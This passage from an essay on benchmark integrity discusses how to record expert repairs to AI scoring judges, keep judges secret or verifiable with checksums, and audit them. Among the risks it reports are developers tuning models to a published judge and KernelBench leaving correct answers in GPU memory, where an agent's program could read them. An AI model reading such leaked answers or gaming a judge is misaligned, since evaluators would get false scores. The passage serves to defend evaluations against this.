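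Those findings concern how creative abilities relate to one another across models, and they could stay the same even if the leaderboard changed. Beaty and colleagues removed the 32 results instead of counting them as failures, which favours the models that produced them. If one of these results scored two standard deviations below average, including it would lower a leading model's overall score, an average over the 67 tests, by about 0.04. Seven of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten are smaller than that. A leaderboard with the 32 results counted as failures would show whether any places depend on this choice, and the team has released the data needed to identify those results.

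AGC-Bench also shows how a log can miss the changes that matter most. An AI agent converted published tests into a common format, including the code that scores the answers, and four people each reviewed 60 to 71 of the conversions. They corrected errors in the files, then approved each test or recorded their reason for rejecting it in a shared tracking file. Beaty and colleagues don't mention a log of the corrections, which matter more to the results because only the tests that were kept affect models' scores. The agent's most common fault was to invent scoring rules where the original paper was vague, so some of the reviewers' corrections may have decided what counted as a good answer.

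### What the records cost

Recording a repair takes less time than making it. If each record took 15 minutes, the 31 for InteractBench would take under eight hours. Version-control software, which programmers use to track changes to code, already stores the date, the author and the exact change, and gives each version its own identifier. But this only helps if people link their results to the version they used. Zavattari and colleagues admit that they didn't record the exact code version for most of their runs.

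Software can also write some of the notes. In AGC-Bench, the agent added an entry to a shared file whenever it found a new quirk in a dataset, and the team consulted this file before each session. A similar agent could draft a record of an intervention from the code change and the test results. These don't show which models' answers the expert had read beforehand, so the expert has to write that down, preferably before starting the repair, because nobody is likely to remember it accurately months later.

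### Open and secret judges

A greater risk is that a published judge can end up in training data. Agrawal and colleagues warn that developers could tune models to score well on FinTradeBench without improving their financial reasoning.

To look for signs that models had memorised the problems, Li and colleagues compared average success rates on problems released from each year onwards. They found no sudden change for any of six models. But this only tests for exposure to the problems and to solutions that were already on the internet, so it can't rule out memorisation by models trained after the judges' release.

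Keeping the judge secret avoids this exposure but makes faults harder to find. UTBoost could find 26 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the tests were public. Hiding the judge from the public also fails if agents can access the answers during a run. Zhu and colleagues mention that KernelBench left correct answers in GPU memory, where a program could read them.

A team can publish most of the record even if it keeps the judge secret. Task identifiers, dates, the number of changed verdicts and the scores under both versions of the judge reveal almost nothing about how to solve a task. Only the code change and the answers that exposed the fault need protection, so the team has no good reason to withhold the list of tasks where experts intervened.

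If part of the judge stays hidden, the team can calculate the judge's checksum before scoring any model and publish it somewhere that records the date independently. When the team later releases the judge, anyone can recalculate the checksum and confirm that the file hasn't changed since that date. This would provide outside evidence of the freeze date, which private notes don't.

A checksum can reveal the contents of a file short enough to guess, such as a single multiple-choice answer, because someone can calculate the checksum of every possibility and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the file before calculating the checksum prevents this. A team could also publish checksums for several versions and later reveal only the version with the most convenient scores, so each checksum needs a version number, and the team should state which version produced the scores. A matching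 checksum proves that the judge is the same but doesn't prove that its judgments are correct.

Another option is to publish some tests and withhold the rest. InteractBench has 100 tests for most problems, so its team could release 50 and keep 50. A model that had memorised the public tests would do noticeably better on them than on the withheld ones. But the same interactor runs both halves, so withholding test inputs would not hide the part of the solution contained in the 1847E interactor.

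The team could instead keep the judges in its latest snapshot secret and release them when the next snapshot appears six months later. Developers couldn't train models on the current judges, and outsiders could eventually inspect every repair. But other researchers couldn't run the current judges on their own machines, and letting them do so was one of the main reasons for building these judges. The experts would also have to repair new judges for every snapshot.

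Outside auditors can check a secret judge in the meantime. A team could give them both versions of the judge and the stored answers, and the auditors could publish the number of changed verdicts and each model's score under each version without revealing any code. The auditors should choose some of the tasks themselves, since a team that picks its own examples may pick the repairs that went best.

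The auditor can be an AI model. Zavattari and colleagues gave their code and results to a leading model with instructions to refute their claims. It reported six findings, which led them to change how they selected some results, recalculate the uncertainty of others and run additional experiments. An audit like this costs little and can cover every repair. If the judge is secret, however, the team would need a model that runs on its own machines, because sending the code to a hosted model would reveal it to a company whose models the benchmark may be scoring.
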